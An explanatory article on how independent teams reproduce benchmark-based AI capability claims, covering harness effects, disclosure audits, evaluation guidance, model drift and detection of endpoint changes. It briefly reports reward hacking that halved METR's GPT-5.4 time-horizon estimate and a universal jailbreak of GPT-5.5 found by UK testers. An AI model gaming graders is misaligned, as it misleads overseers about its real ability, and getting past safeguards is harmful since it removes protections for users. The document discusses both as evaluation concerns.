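# Reproducing AI capability claims: how independent teams check a result, and how shared testing environments help

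## What it means to reproduce a claim about an AI system

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a certain kind of task. A developer usually backs it with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To reproduce the claim, people outside the original team run the same test on the same system and see whether they get the same score, within some margin. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, point out that developers and regulators use such results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that other organizations use them to decide which tasks to automate.

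A score depends on both the model and the test setup, so much of the work of checking a claim goes into the setup.

### From the model to the published score

Suppose a company says that its coding agent solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified, an older, much-studied benchmark of 500 real issues that the maintainers of 12 open-source programming projects once fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the issue, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patched code then goes through "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the problem is gone, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. A patch has to pass both sets to count as a solution, so a score of 70% means the agent solved 350 problems.

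The model itself only takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program without other software, and that software is the harness (some authors call it a scaffold). Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a harness four elements:

- a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result
- tools for reading and changing things outside the model
- a method for choosing what stays in the limited text the model can see at once
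- controls, such as limits and checks, that work whether or not the model follows its instructions

Claude Code, for example, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Benchmark authors also use "harness" for the software that launches the tasks and records the scores, but "evaluation framework" is a clearer name for that. The company also had to set a budget for how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), attempts, hours and dollars the agent could use on a problem.

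The agent works inside a test environment, which consists of the task's files, installed software, network access, memory and time limits. For coding tasks this is usually a container, a packaged set of software that runs the same way on different machines. Containers can break, and this can affect the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 334 problems scores 70% out of 477 but only 67% out of 500, so a reader needs to know which denominator the company used.

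The last component is the grader, which turns an output into a score. In this example, the grader is the two sets of tests. On other benchmarks, it may be a person, a second language model that judges the first one's work, or a text-matching rule that looks for the right letter in a multiple-choice answer. A run is one complete pass of the agent over all the problems. The published figure may come from a single run or from the average of several.

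These choices affect some tests more than others. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's output is) ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test this short. Agent results are more sensitive to the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company's 70% is therefore a result for a particular combination of model, harness and settings. Carro and colleagues distinguish the identity of the tested system (its name, its version, whether someone has fine-tuned it) from its operating context (the route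 of access, the settings, the tools, the token limits, the hardware), and a second team needs to know both.

### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

Three words cover the ways of checking a result, and from here on they have fixed meanings.

- *Repeat*: the same team uses the same setup. The company puts its agent through the 500 problems again.
- *Reproduce*: another team uses the same setup. An outside group takes the company's model, harness, containers and tests and runs them itself.
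- *Replicate*: another team uses its own setup. The outside group tests the same model with a harness it has written, or with new problems of the same kind.

These are the current meanings at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Until May 2020, the ACM used "replicated" for a result that another team had confirmed with the authors' own materials, and "reproduced" for one confirmed without them. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (ACM, 2020) swapped the two terms, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match usage in other sciences. The ACM did not change the badges on older papers, so a badge on a 2019 paper can mean the opposite of the same badge on a 2021 paper. Barba (2018) cataloged usage in many fields and found groups using the terms "in utter contradiction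 with each other".

The US National Academies define the terms differently in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, whoever does the work. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. If an outside group runs its own harness on the original 500 problems, the result is a replication by the ACM's definition. By the National Academies' definitions it seems to be neither a reproduction nor a replication, if the problems count as the data, because the group used new code on the same data. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) call such a result "robust" in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Readers should check how an AI paper defines these terms before drawing conclusions from them.

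### What each check can show

Repeating a test shows whether the result is stable. Language models can give different outputs to the same input, so a single run may be a lucky one. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) did 30 runs of a published experiment in which GPT-3.5 looked for security flaws in C and C++ code. For one configuration, accuracy stayed between 50% and about 54%, while precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82%. Readers would have learned very little from the precision of one run. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a team can get the same wrong answer every time.

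Reproducing a test shows whether the original report is accurate and complete. Often the report proves too incomplete for anyone to check its accuracy. Angermeir and colleagues started from 85 software engineering papers that used language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked usable. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. Scripts were missing, or the authors had not recorded which versions of other software their code needed. The team partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three.

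One of the failures shows how hard such a result is to interpret. Pan and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 translated programs from Python into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. In 15 new runs, Angermeir's team got figures between roughly 46% and 55%, a gap that chance does not explain. But Pan's team had not specified which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir's team had to pick one, and they also had to assemble the software for running the translated programs. The original figure may have been wrong, or it may have been right for a model that behaved differently. The attempt did show that the published description was not enough to reproduce the original figure.

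The figures in a successful reproduction can differ from the originals. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) treats two results as agreeing if the difference is within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment and does not change the paper's main claims. A reproduced result can still be wrong. The National Academies explain that if an error in the code goes unnoticed, a second team that runs the same code will repeat it. If the company's tests accept some broken patches, the outside group will accept them too and arrive at the same 70%.

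Replication can catch errors of that sort because the second team does not use the first team's code. It also shows whether the finding holds in a different setup, but a disagreement has more possible causes. Suppose the outside group uses its own harness and gets 60%. Given how much a harness can change a score, this suggests that the 70% depended on the company's harness. That is useful to anyone who plans to use the model with a different harness, but it does not refute the company's claim. The National Academies hold that one failed replication does not conclusively refute a claim and that a successful one does not guarantee it. There is a good case for reproducing a result before replicating it, because a group that has already obtained 70% with the company's setup can change one part at a time and see which changes move the score.

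Models that run on a company's servers don't fit these categories well. Angermeir and colleagues started with the ACM's definitions but then used the two terms interchangeably. They did so because a model that may have changed since the first experiment doesn't count as the same measuring system, and because their work wasn't an independent replication either. A team in that position would probably inform readers best by calling its work an attempted reproduction and listing every known departure from the original.

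### A reproducible score can still measure the wrong thing

If the outside group gets 70%, and a third group does too, the number is reliable, but it still describes only 500 problems and their tests. Whether it supports the statement "this agent can fix software bugs" is a question of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. It breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

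Other teams can reproduce a benchmark score even when it is poor evidence of the claimed capability. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, however often other teams confirmed it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that public benchmarks let anyone verify a score, and that researchers then mostly report the score as if it were the capability itself.

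METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap directly for coding agents. It asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution, without telling them who or what had written the patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, because they were badly written, broke other code, or did not fix the problem.

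Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. After METR scaled the results to allow for this, the maintainers' approval rate for the agents' patches was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average. Passing the tests is therefore different from being acceptable to a maintainer, and rerunning the same tests would not have revealed the difference. The finding does not show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks that better elicitation, meaning more work on prompts and setup to bring out an agent's best performance, could fix many of the rejected patches.

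Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI observes that the tests in these projects check one specific change, so they may reject a correct solution that solves the problem differently. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Every faithful reproduction also repeats errors of this kind.

### Why shared code and data are no longer enough

In earlier machine learning research, a typical experiment trained a model on a dataset and measured its predictions. Another team could redo the work from files, since these could hold nearly everything in the experiment. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried this on highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, with a limit of 40 hours for each. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies that had shared both code and data,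 and five of the fifteen that had shared only data. Even untidy or incomplete code was enough. These samples are small. Conferences were already encouraging researchers to share code. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to expect it with accepted papers in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues report that the share of papers with code rose from under 50% to nearly 75% in a year. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 conference papers and found that the share offering both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28%. However, they did not rerun any experiments, and their estimate applies the success rates from Gundersen's 22 studies to the whole field.

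Those rates come from a period when the second team could have its own copy of everything the experiment used. Many capability claims now concern models that outsiders can reach only over the internet and that their owners can change or withdraw. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle Angermeir and colleagues met that was specific to commercial language models, and the team could do nothing about it. One of their five runnable studies had used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 for most of its work. The study's code was still available, but OpenAI had withdrawn the model, so no one could rerun most of the study.

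The other change is that the systems now take actions. An older image classifier received a fixed file of pictures and returned labels. A coding agent installs packages, runs programs and sometimes searches the web, so its score can depend on the state of the whole computer and anything it can reach. Copying the agent's code doesn't reproduce all of these conditions, which is one reason some groups now package tasks, environments and graders together as shared testbeds.

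## Stating the claim so that others can test it

A second team cannot test the claim "our model solves 70% of the benchmark" because it leaves out the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how developers have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. Neither format goes through peer review, where a referee could ask for the missing details.

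Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, proposes three questions for any such claim: what is being claimed, what was actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. For the coding agent, METR's study of project maintainers gave reason to doubt that passing the benchmark's tests is good evidence of fixing software bugs. A second team can start by checking what the company tested if the company has written a specification, a description complete enough for outsiders to run the test without guessing.

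### How many published claims outsiders can check

Such descriptions seem to be rare. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Archie Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

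The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what a checker would need. All three could affect the 70% claim. If the agent had several attempts at each problem, "solves" could mean that the first patch worked or that any of them did. The procedure is incomplete if the company names the benchmark but gives no token limit. And even if the company described everything perfectly, outsiders would have nothing to run if it kept its harness private. Clearer wording takes almost no effort, and a full list of settings takes perhaps a page. Access is harder to provide because the company may regard the harness as a trade secret.

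Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the 21% is a rough figure. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to share omissions. The rubric was custom-made, so a stricter or looser one would give a different figure. The sample also included claims about safety and reliability, so 21% is not the rate for benchmark scores alone. The audit measured whether the documents gave enough information to check the claims, not whether the claims were true, so all of the other 48 could be correct.

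A larger audit found a similar pattern. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the pages that document a model) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different documents and scales, so the 21% and 38% figures are not directly comparable, but in both audits most claims fell short of the top rating.

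More disclosure would help only up to a point. A good specification makes a claim testable, but someone still has to run the test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the checklist NeurIPS requires from authors is self-reported, so an author who invented the results could tick every box.

### Different claims need different evidence

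A company can disclose every setting and still draw the wrong conclusion from its score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends that evaluators first state which kind they are testing.

A claim of *capability under strong elicitation* is that a system can do a type of task when the setup is designed to bring out its best credible performance. The evaluator should choose the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The report should describe these choices, give the tokens, cost and time used, and explain why the setup is a fair proxy for the capability.

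A *controlled comparison* is a claim that one system outperforms another under shared conditions. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and runs both systems in the same harness, or in a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time-horizon estimates as an example. These express an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it is likely to complete, measured by how long they take humans. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to a new evaluation framework, it announced the change and retested models so that a difference between two scores would reflect the models rather than the change in setup.

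A claim of *safeguard robustness* is that a system's protections, such as filters and monitors, hold up against a particular kind of attacker. The evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack such an attacker could manage, and report which safeguards were on, how the attack worked and how much effort went into it. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a custom attack harness for GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A failed attempt using only simple prompts would have shown only that the model resists such prompts.

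The same score can support one of these claims and not another. Suppose the company got its 70% with its own carefully tuned harness and a large budget. That score is good evidence of what the agent can do under strong elicitation. But if a rival has published 64% with a different harness, the company cannot conclude that its model is better, because changing the harness alone can move scores on this benchmark by more than six points.

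Suppose instead that an outside lab ran both models in one simple harness with equal budgets, and also got 70% and 64%. The comparison is sound for that setup, but the 70% no longer shows the most that the model can do, because a harness with better tools might raise the score. OpenAI says evaluators should present a score that is still rising as the budget grows as performance at that budget, and as a lower bound on the capability.

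If a model completes only 5% of a set of hacking tasks because it refuses most of them, the low score is not evidence that it lacks the skill. The score is also not good evidence of robust safeguards, because nobody tried to get around the refusals.

The playbook comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how others test its models. It recommends that evaluators of those models run at least a baseline in Codex, OpenAI's own product. The distinction between the types of claim doesn't depend on that advice. OpenAI acknowledges that the playbook does not settle how to test claims about what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

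### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to set out what evaluators should record and report. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who test language models and agents. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31.

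*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reviews the draft practice by practice. The draft's recommendations for evaluators include documenting their settings, quantifying uncertainty, qualifying their claims, and considering publishing results for each test item as well as the overall score. Item-level results are especially useful to a second team, because two teams can both report 350 solved problems out of 500 even when their agents solved noticeably different sets.

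The Princeton researchers' main recommendation is that NIST treat reliability as a theme throughout the guide rather than an optional extra. Measuring reliability involves running each task several times. The draft lists the number of trials per item as one setting among many, to be weighed against cost. The researchers want it to be a basic requirement because, when they ran each task five times under identical conditions, the same agent often got different results. On their evidence, a claim that omits the number of runs is incomplete.

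NIST has since moved on to other kinds of test. In November 2026 it requested comments on a separate draft about measuring "uplift" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift is roughly how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something.

The second document comes from a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at third-party evaluators. It is also guidance that nobody has to follow. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the following:

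- the model version and the provider that served it
- the commit hash of the evaluation code, a string that identifies one exact state of the code
- the inference settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the prompt templates and the scoring configuration
- the number of trials per item
- whether the model's safeguards were on

The provider matters because companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its abilities. The Network also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, so that readers can trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

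The Network also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to improve performance do so on different test items from those they use for the final score. It calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. If the company tuned its harness on the same 500 problems it used for the reported score, another team could reproduce the 70% exactly and still find that the agent does worse on new problems. A specification should therefore state which problems the company used for tuning.

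The document doesn't cover tests of agents, which limits its use for anyone checking a coding agent. The Network says that many of its practices still apply to these tests, but refers readers elsewhere for harness design and test environments. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

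Canada's contribution to the same effort, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds the evaluator's relationship with the developer to the information evaluators should share. It also lists what they should withhold, including test questions that could help someone build a weapon or that might end up in the training data of later models. In those cases, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated the dataset, and perhaps provide synthetic examples.

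The third document, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, has more legal weight. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity is, roughly, whether the test supports conclusions about the systems and conditions tested, and external validity is whether the results carry over to other conditions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it commits developers to this requirement and gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

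Even so, a company can have a duty to make its evaluations reproducible without having a duty to publish everything an outsider would need to reproduce them. Whether outsiders can check a score in a blog post therefore depends mostly on whether the company chooses to help them.

### Rewriting the 70% claim

Suppose the company does decide to help. It might publish the specification below. The details are invented, apart from the benchmark and its tests.

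| Item | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Capability under strong elicitation, for this model in this harness |
| Model | Snapshot dated September 2, 2026, served by the company itself, high reasoning effort, default temperature, standard safeguards on |
| Test dates | September 14 to 18, 2026 |
| Harness | Version 2.3, public code, with the commit hash; a command line and a file editor; no web access |
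| Budget | One attempt per problem, at most 2 million tokens and 60 minutes |
| Task version | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 problems, with identifiers for the dataset and the containers |
| Grader | The benchmark's own fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests |
| Exceptions | A problem that exceeds the budget counts as unsolved; a container that fails to start gets one restart, then counts as unsolved; a patch that passes by cheating counts as unsolved |
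| Tuning | The company tuned the harness on 200 other issues and on none of the 500 |
| Runs | Five, solving 344, 347, 350, 353 and 356 problems |
| Agreement | Another team's five-run average is within 3 percentage points |

The claim can then be a single sentence with a link to the table: "The September 2 snapshot of our model solved an average of 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified across five runs in September 2026, using version 2.3 of our harness and one attempt per problem."

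The model entry names a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version of the model. Many providers also offer an alias, a general name whose underlying version they can change at any time, so a claim about an alias may refer to a different model a month later.

The exceptions matter because the same work gives different percentages depending on how the company handles them. If ten containers fail to start in every run, the company could drop those problems from the total, count them as failures or keep restarting the containers.

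How a team handles cheating can affect the result even more. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing the work. Two teams with identical runs could therefore report very different results if only one checked for reward hacking. A full specification would define cheating and identify who checks for it, because what counts as cheating is open to interpretation.

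If the company is unwilling to disclose some of this, most likely the harness, it can make a smaller claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls this "right-scaling", which means weakening a conclusion until the accessible evidence can support it. The idea works just as well for capability claims. The company could run the model in an open-source harness, get perhaps 63%, and publish that as the figure for others to check. It could still mention the 70%, but say that outsiders have to take that result on trust.

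### Fixing the margin before the rerun

The last line of the table is the most likely to be missing from published claims. Without it, a second team that gets 66% has no agreed way to decide whether it reproduced the result. The company can call 66% close enough and a critic can call it a failure, because each can choose a standard after seeing the number.

The remedy is preregistration, which means settling the plan before collecting the data. For AI evaluations, the Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator starts working with the model. A team that wants to check the 70% figure could write its report with blanks for the numbers, send the plan to the company so it can point out mistakes, and post a dated copy in public. The team should also specify in the plan which conclusion it will draw from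 each possible result.

With the margin in the table, an average between 67% and 73% counts as agreement. Three points is slightly more than the difference that chance alone should usually produce between two five-run averages on 500 problems. A result of 68.4% would confirm the claim, while 64% would count as disagreement. So would 76%, even though it is higher than claimed, because it would mean that something in the setup differed from the description.

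The right margin depends on the claim as well as the noise. If the company had claimed that its model beats a rival's 68%, a second result of 67.5% would be within three points of the original but contradict the claim. For a controlled comparison, the teams should rerun both systems and set the margin on the difference between their scores.

*RECLAIM* (2026) uses a similar device in automated checking. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce the central claims of machine learning papers. An auditor grades each attempt using the paper's claim, which already has a match target attached, and a scoring rubric with fixed wording. The auditor does not accept a number as verified just because the agent's program printed it, and gives a low score to a run with no supporting evidence. Human teams could usefully adopt that last rule and publish their logs with their averages.

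Preregistration also guards against bias in debugging. Test software usually needs debugging, and the Network advises evaluators to check early that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible advice for catching a misconfigured model, but it creates a bias when the team's purpose is to check the developer's score. The team looks for bugs when early results are low and stops when they match, so errors that raise the score survive. The team can limit this bias by debugging on a few problems outside the 500, labeling those runs as trials, and then freezing every setting before the five runs that count.

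Some departures from the specification will be unavoidable, and the plan should list those the team knows about in advance. A slightly different processor probably doesn't matter much, but a different model does. If the company has withdrawn the September 2 snapshot and the team has to use a later one, a result of 64% neither confirms nor contradicts the original claim, whatever margin the two sides agreed on.

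## Getting access to the same model

The company's specification names a snapshot dated September 2, 2026, so the second team needs to send its 500 problems to that snapshot. The team cannot get its own copy of most leading models, so it sends requests to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider serves a particular model, and sees only the responses. The provider can change the model without changing the name the team uses to request it.

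A team that tries to reproduce a result may not get the same model the original team tested. The provider may point an alias at a newer version, or update the model or the software that runs it without an announcement. A different host may run the same model with other settings, or store its parameters at lower numerical precision to save money. A team that gets 64% instead of the reported 70% cannot tell from the score which of these changes happened, if any did. The provider may also withdraw the model altogether.

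### Models that change under the same name

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several kinds of task and concluded that the behavior of the same service "can change substantially in a relatively short amount of time" (quoted on the law firm Foley's website). But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the versions in that study were openly different ones. The study therefore shows what can happen to someone who keeps using an alias across an update, but not that a fixed version drifts.

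Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked GPT models for 18 months, up to December 2025. Using the same prompts and test compounds throughout, they asked the models to predict a material's band gap (roughly, the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct electricity) from its chemical formula. The furthest a model's typical error moved from its own average was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

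The 43% figure is the most convincing, because Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a change in OpenAI's endpoint on November 20, 2024. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because each is the most extreme of several measurements, and the study does not separate changes in the model from the ordinary randomness of its outputs.

A clearer case comes from a project to translate Korean royal court records. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) sent 300 documents to an alias for one of Google's Gemma models and got 300 translations. When they later ran identical code with the same prompts and parameters, the average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of the 300 outputs were empty.

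The model had started to write out its reasoning before answering, and the reasoning used up the limit of 2,048 output tokens. The endpoint rejected all three settings that might have turned the reasoning off. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens fixed most of the documents, but 34 still did not finish. A benchmark would normally count an empty output as a failure, so a team that looked only at the score might have concluded that the model could no longer translate. Gemma is an open-weight model, and its parameters may have stayed the same while the host changed how it ran the model.

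### Models that providers withdraw

OpenAI released Codex, a model for writing code, in August 2021 and announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model. By then nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, according to *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026). Angermeir's team couldn't rerun most of one study because OpenAI had withdrawn code-davinci-002, a model in the Codex family.

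Hosts withdraw open-weight models too, and sometimes much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used a commercial host to test how consistently eight open models could identify the rules and conditions in a prompt. The measurements ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026. When Sarkar queried the models again on August 17, four of the eight endpoints returned a notice that the host had retired them on July 15. Ten of the 15 models named anywhere in the study were no longer available.

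The weights of an open model remain available after its endpoint shuts down, so someone with enough hardware could still run the four retired models. However, their installation would differ from the one Sarkar measured, and that difference could change the results.

Retiring a model can also prevent authors from correcting their own mistakes. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds, which would make a slow reasoning model look unavailable. Sarkar withdrew the finding but could not confirm the explanation, because the host had by then retired the models.

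*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median age of the models they tested was 474 days at the time of publication. Among publications from 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old. Many readers who want to reproduce a paper therefore start looking for the model long after the original tests.

### The same weights on different hosts

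Once a developer has released a model's weights, many companies can rent out access to it. Epoch AI tested whether it matters which one a team chooses. It ran several open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the host and averaged four runs for each. The scores differed between hosts for every model, though by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI found a number of faults:

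- Some hosts refused requests because of limits on how many they would accept.
- Some returned empty answers, or answers that broke off before reaching the output limit.
- Some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised, which cut off long answers.
- Some answers took longer than the ten minutes allowed, and a few repeated themselves until they hit the limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. GPT-OSS therefore performed the same at all three effort levels.

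These errors mostly come from how hosts serve the model, so they are little evidence of what the weights can do. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. It normally resolves such errors before publishing its own benchmark results, so the experiment probably overstates the gaps that a careful tester would report. A less careful tester might not notice the errors. Hosts also did worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3, and independent testers usually want to test a model when it is new.

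The software interface can also affect results. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts offer. A team can use the developer's own service as a reference point, but teams with private test questions may be reluctant to do so because third-party hosts often offer better data security guarantees.

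Downloading the weights solves some of these problems. Nobody can update or withdraw a file on the team's own disk, and the team can compare checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) to confirm that it has the same file as the original testers. The team has to run the model itself, which takes expensive hardware for the largest models. The team also has to choose the software that runs the model and the template that formats each conversation. An outdated template or a bug in the software can lower the score. The way a team splits a model across several processors also has a small, measurable effect.

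A reproduction can fail even when the models' weights are open. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, reran the mental-health benchmark MentalBench, with the open models on their own machines. Three of these models (DeepSeek-LLaMA, DeepSeek-Qwen and Qwen-3) behaved differently from the originals, and some average ratings moved by more than a point. The team suspects that the versions now available differ from the ones the original authors used. It asked those authors where they had obtained the models but got no answer.

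Weights do not change by themselves, so the two teams probably had different files or ran them differently. The model names alone were not enough to tell which. In the same study, GPT-4o, which the team could reach only through OpenAI's servers, gave almost the same ratings as in the original work. Open weights make an exact match possible, but the first team still has to record which files and settings it used.

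### How outsiders can detect a change

The simplest method is to ask a model the same questions at regular intervals and track its accuracy. This requires only ordinary answers from the provider, but it takes many questions to notice a small change. The DailyBench project tested five models this way four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

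A second method compares the model's answers. A single changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, so the tester collects many answers to the same prompts on two occasions and uses a statistical test to check whether both sets could have come from the same model. This method also needs only ordinary text. The tester can also use it to compare a host's answers with those from a local copy of the weights.

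Chauvin's team proposes a third method, which uses log-probabilities. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Testers can use these numbers to detect changes in the model that don't show up in its text. For example, if an update lowers the probability of the most likely token from 40% to 38%, the model will usually still produce the same token.

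The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For each token, calculate its average log-probability on each occasion and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all the tokens is the test statistic, *S*.
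4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups, calculate *S* again, and repeat this many times. If random groups rarely produce an *S* as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In symbols, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *n* is the number of tokens and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*. Suppose there are two tokens, and the average moves from −0.50 to −0.70 for one and from −1.20 to −1.10 for the other. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, so *S* is 0.15. The shuffling shows whether 0.15 is large compared with the usual fluctuation.

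To compare the three methods, Chauvin's team made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by giving them a little extra training, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The detection score below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the provider has to return | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
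|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (100 on algebra) | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical test on outputs (25 prompts) | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking (one prompt) | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking certainly costs less, but its advantage over fixed questions in overall detection is less certain because the two confidence intervals overlap. It was clearly better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected a change when the team had deleted about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the fixed questions required deleting about 6% and the test on outputs required deleting half. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not fully apply to much larger models.

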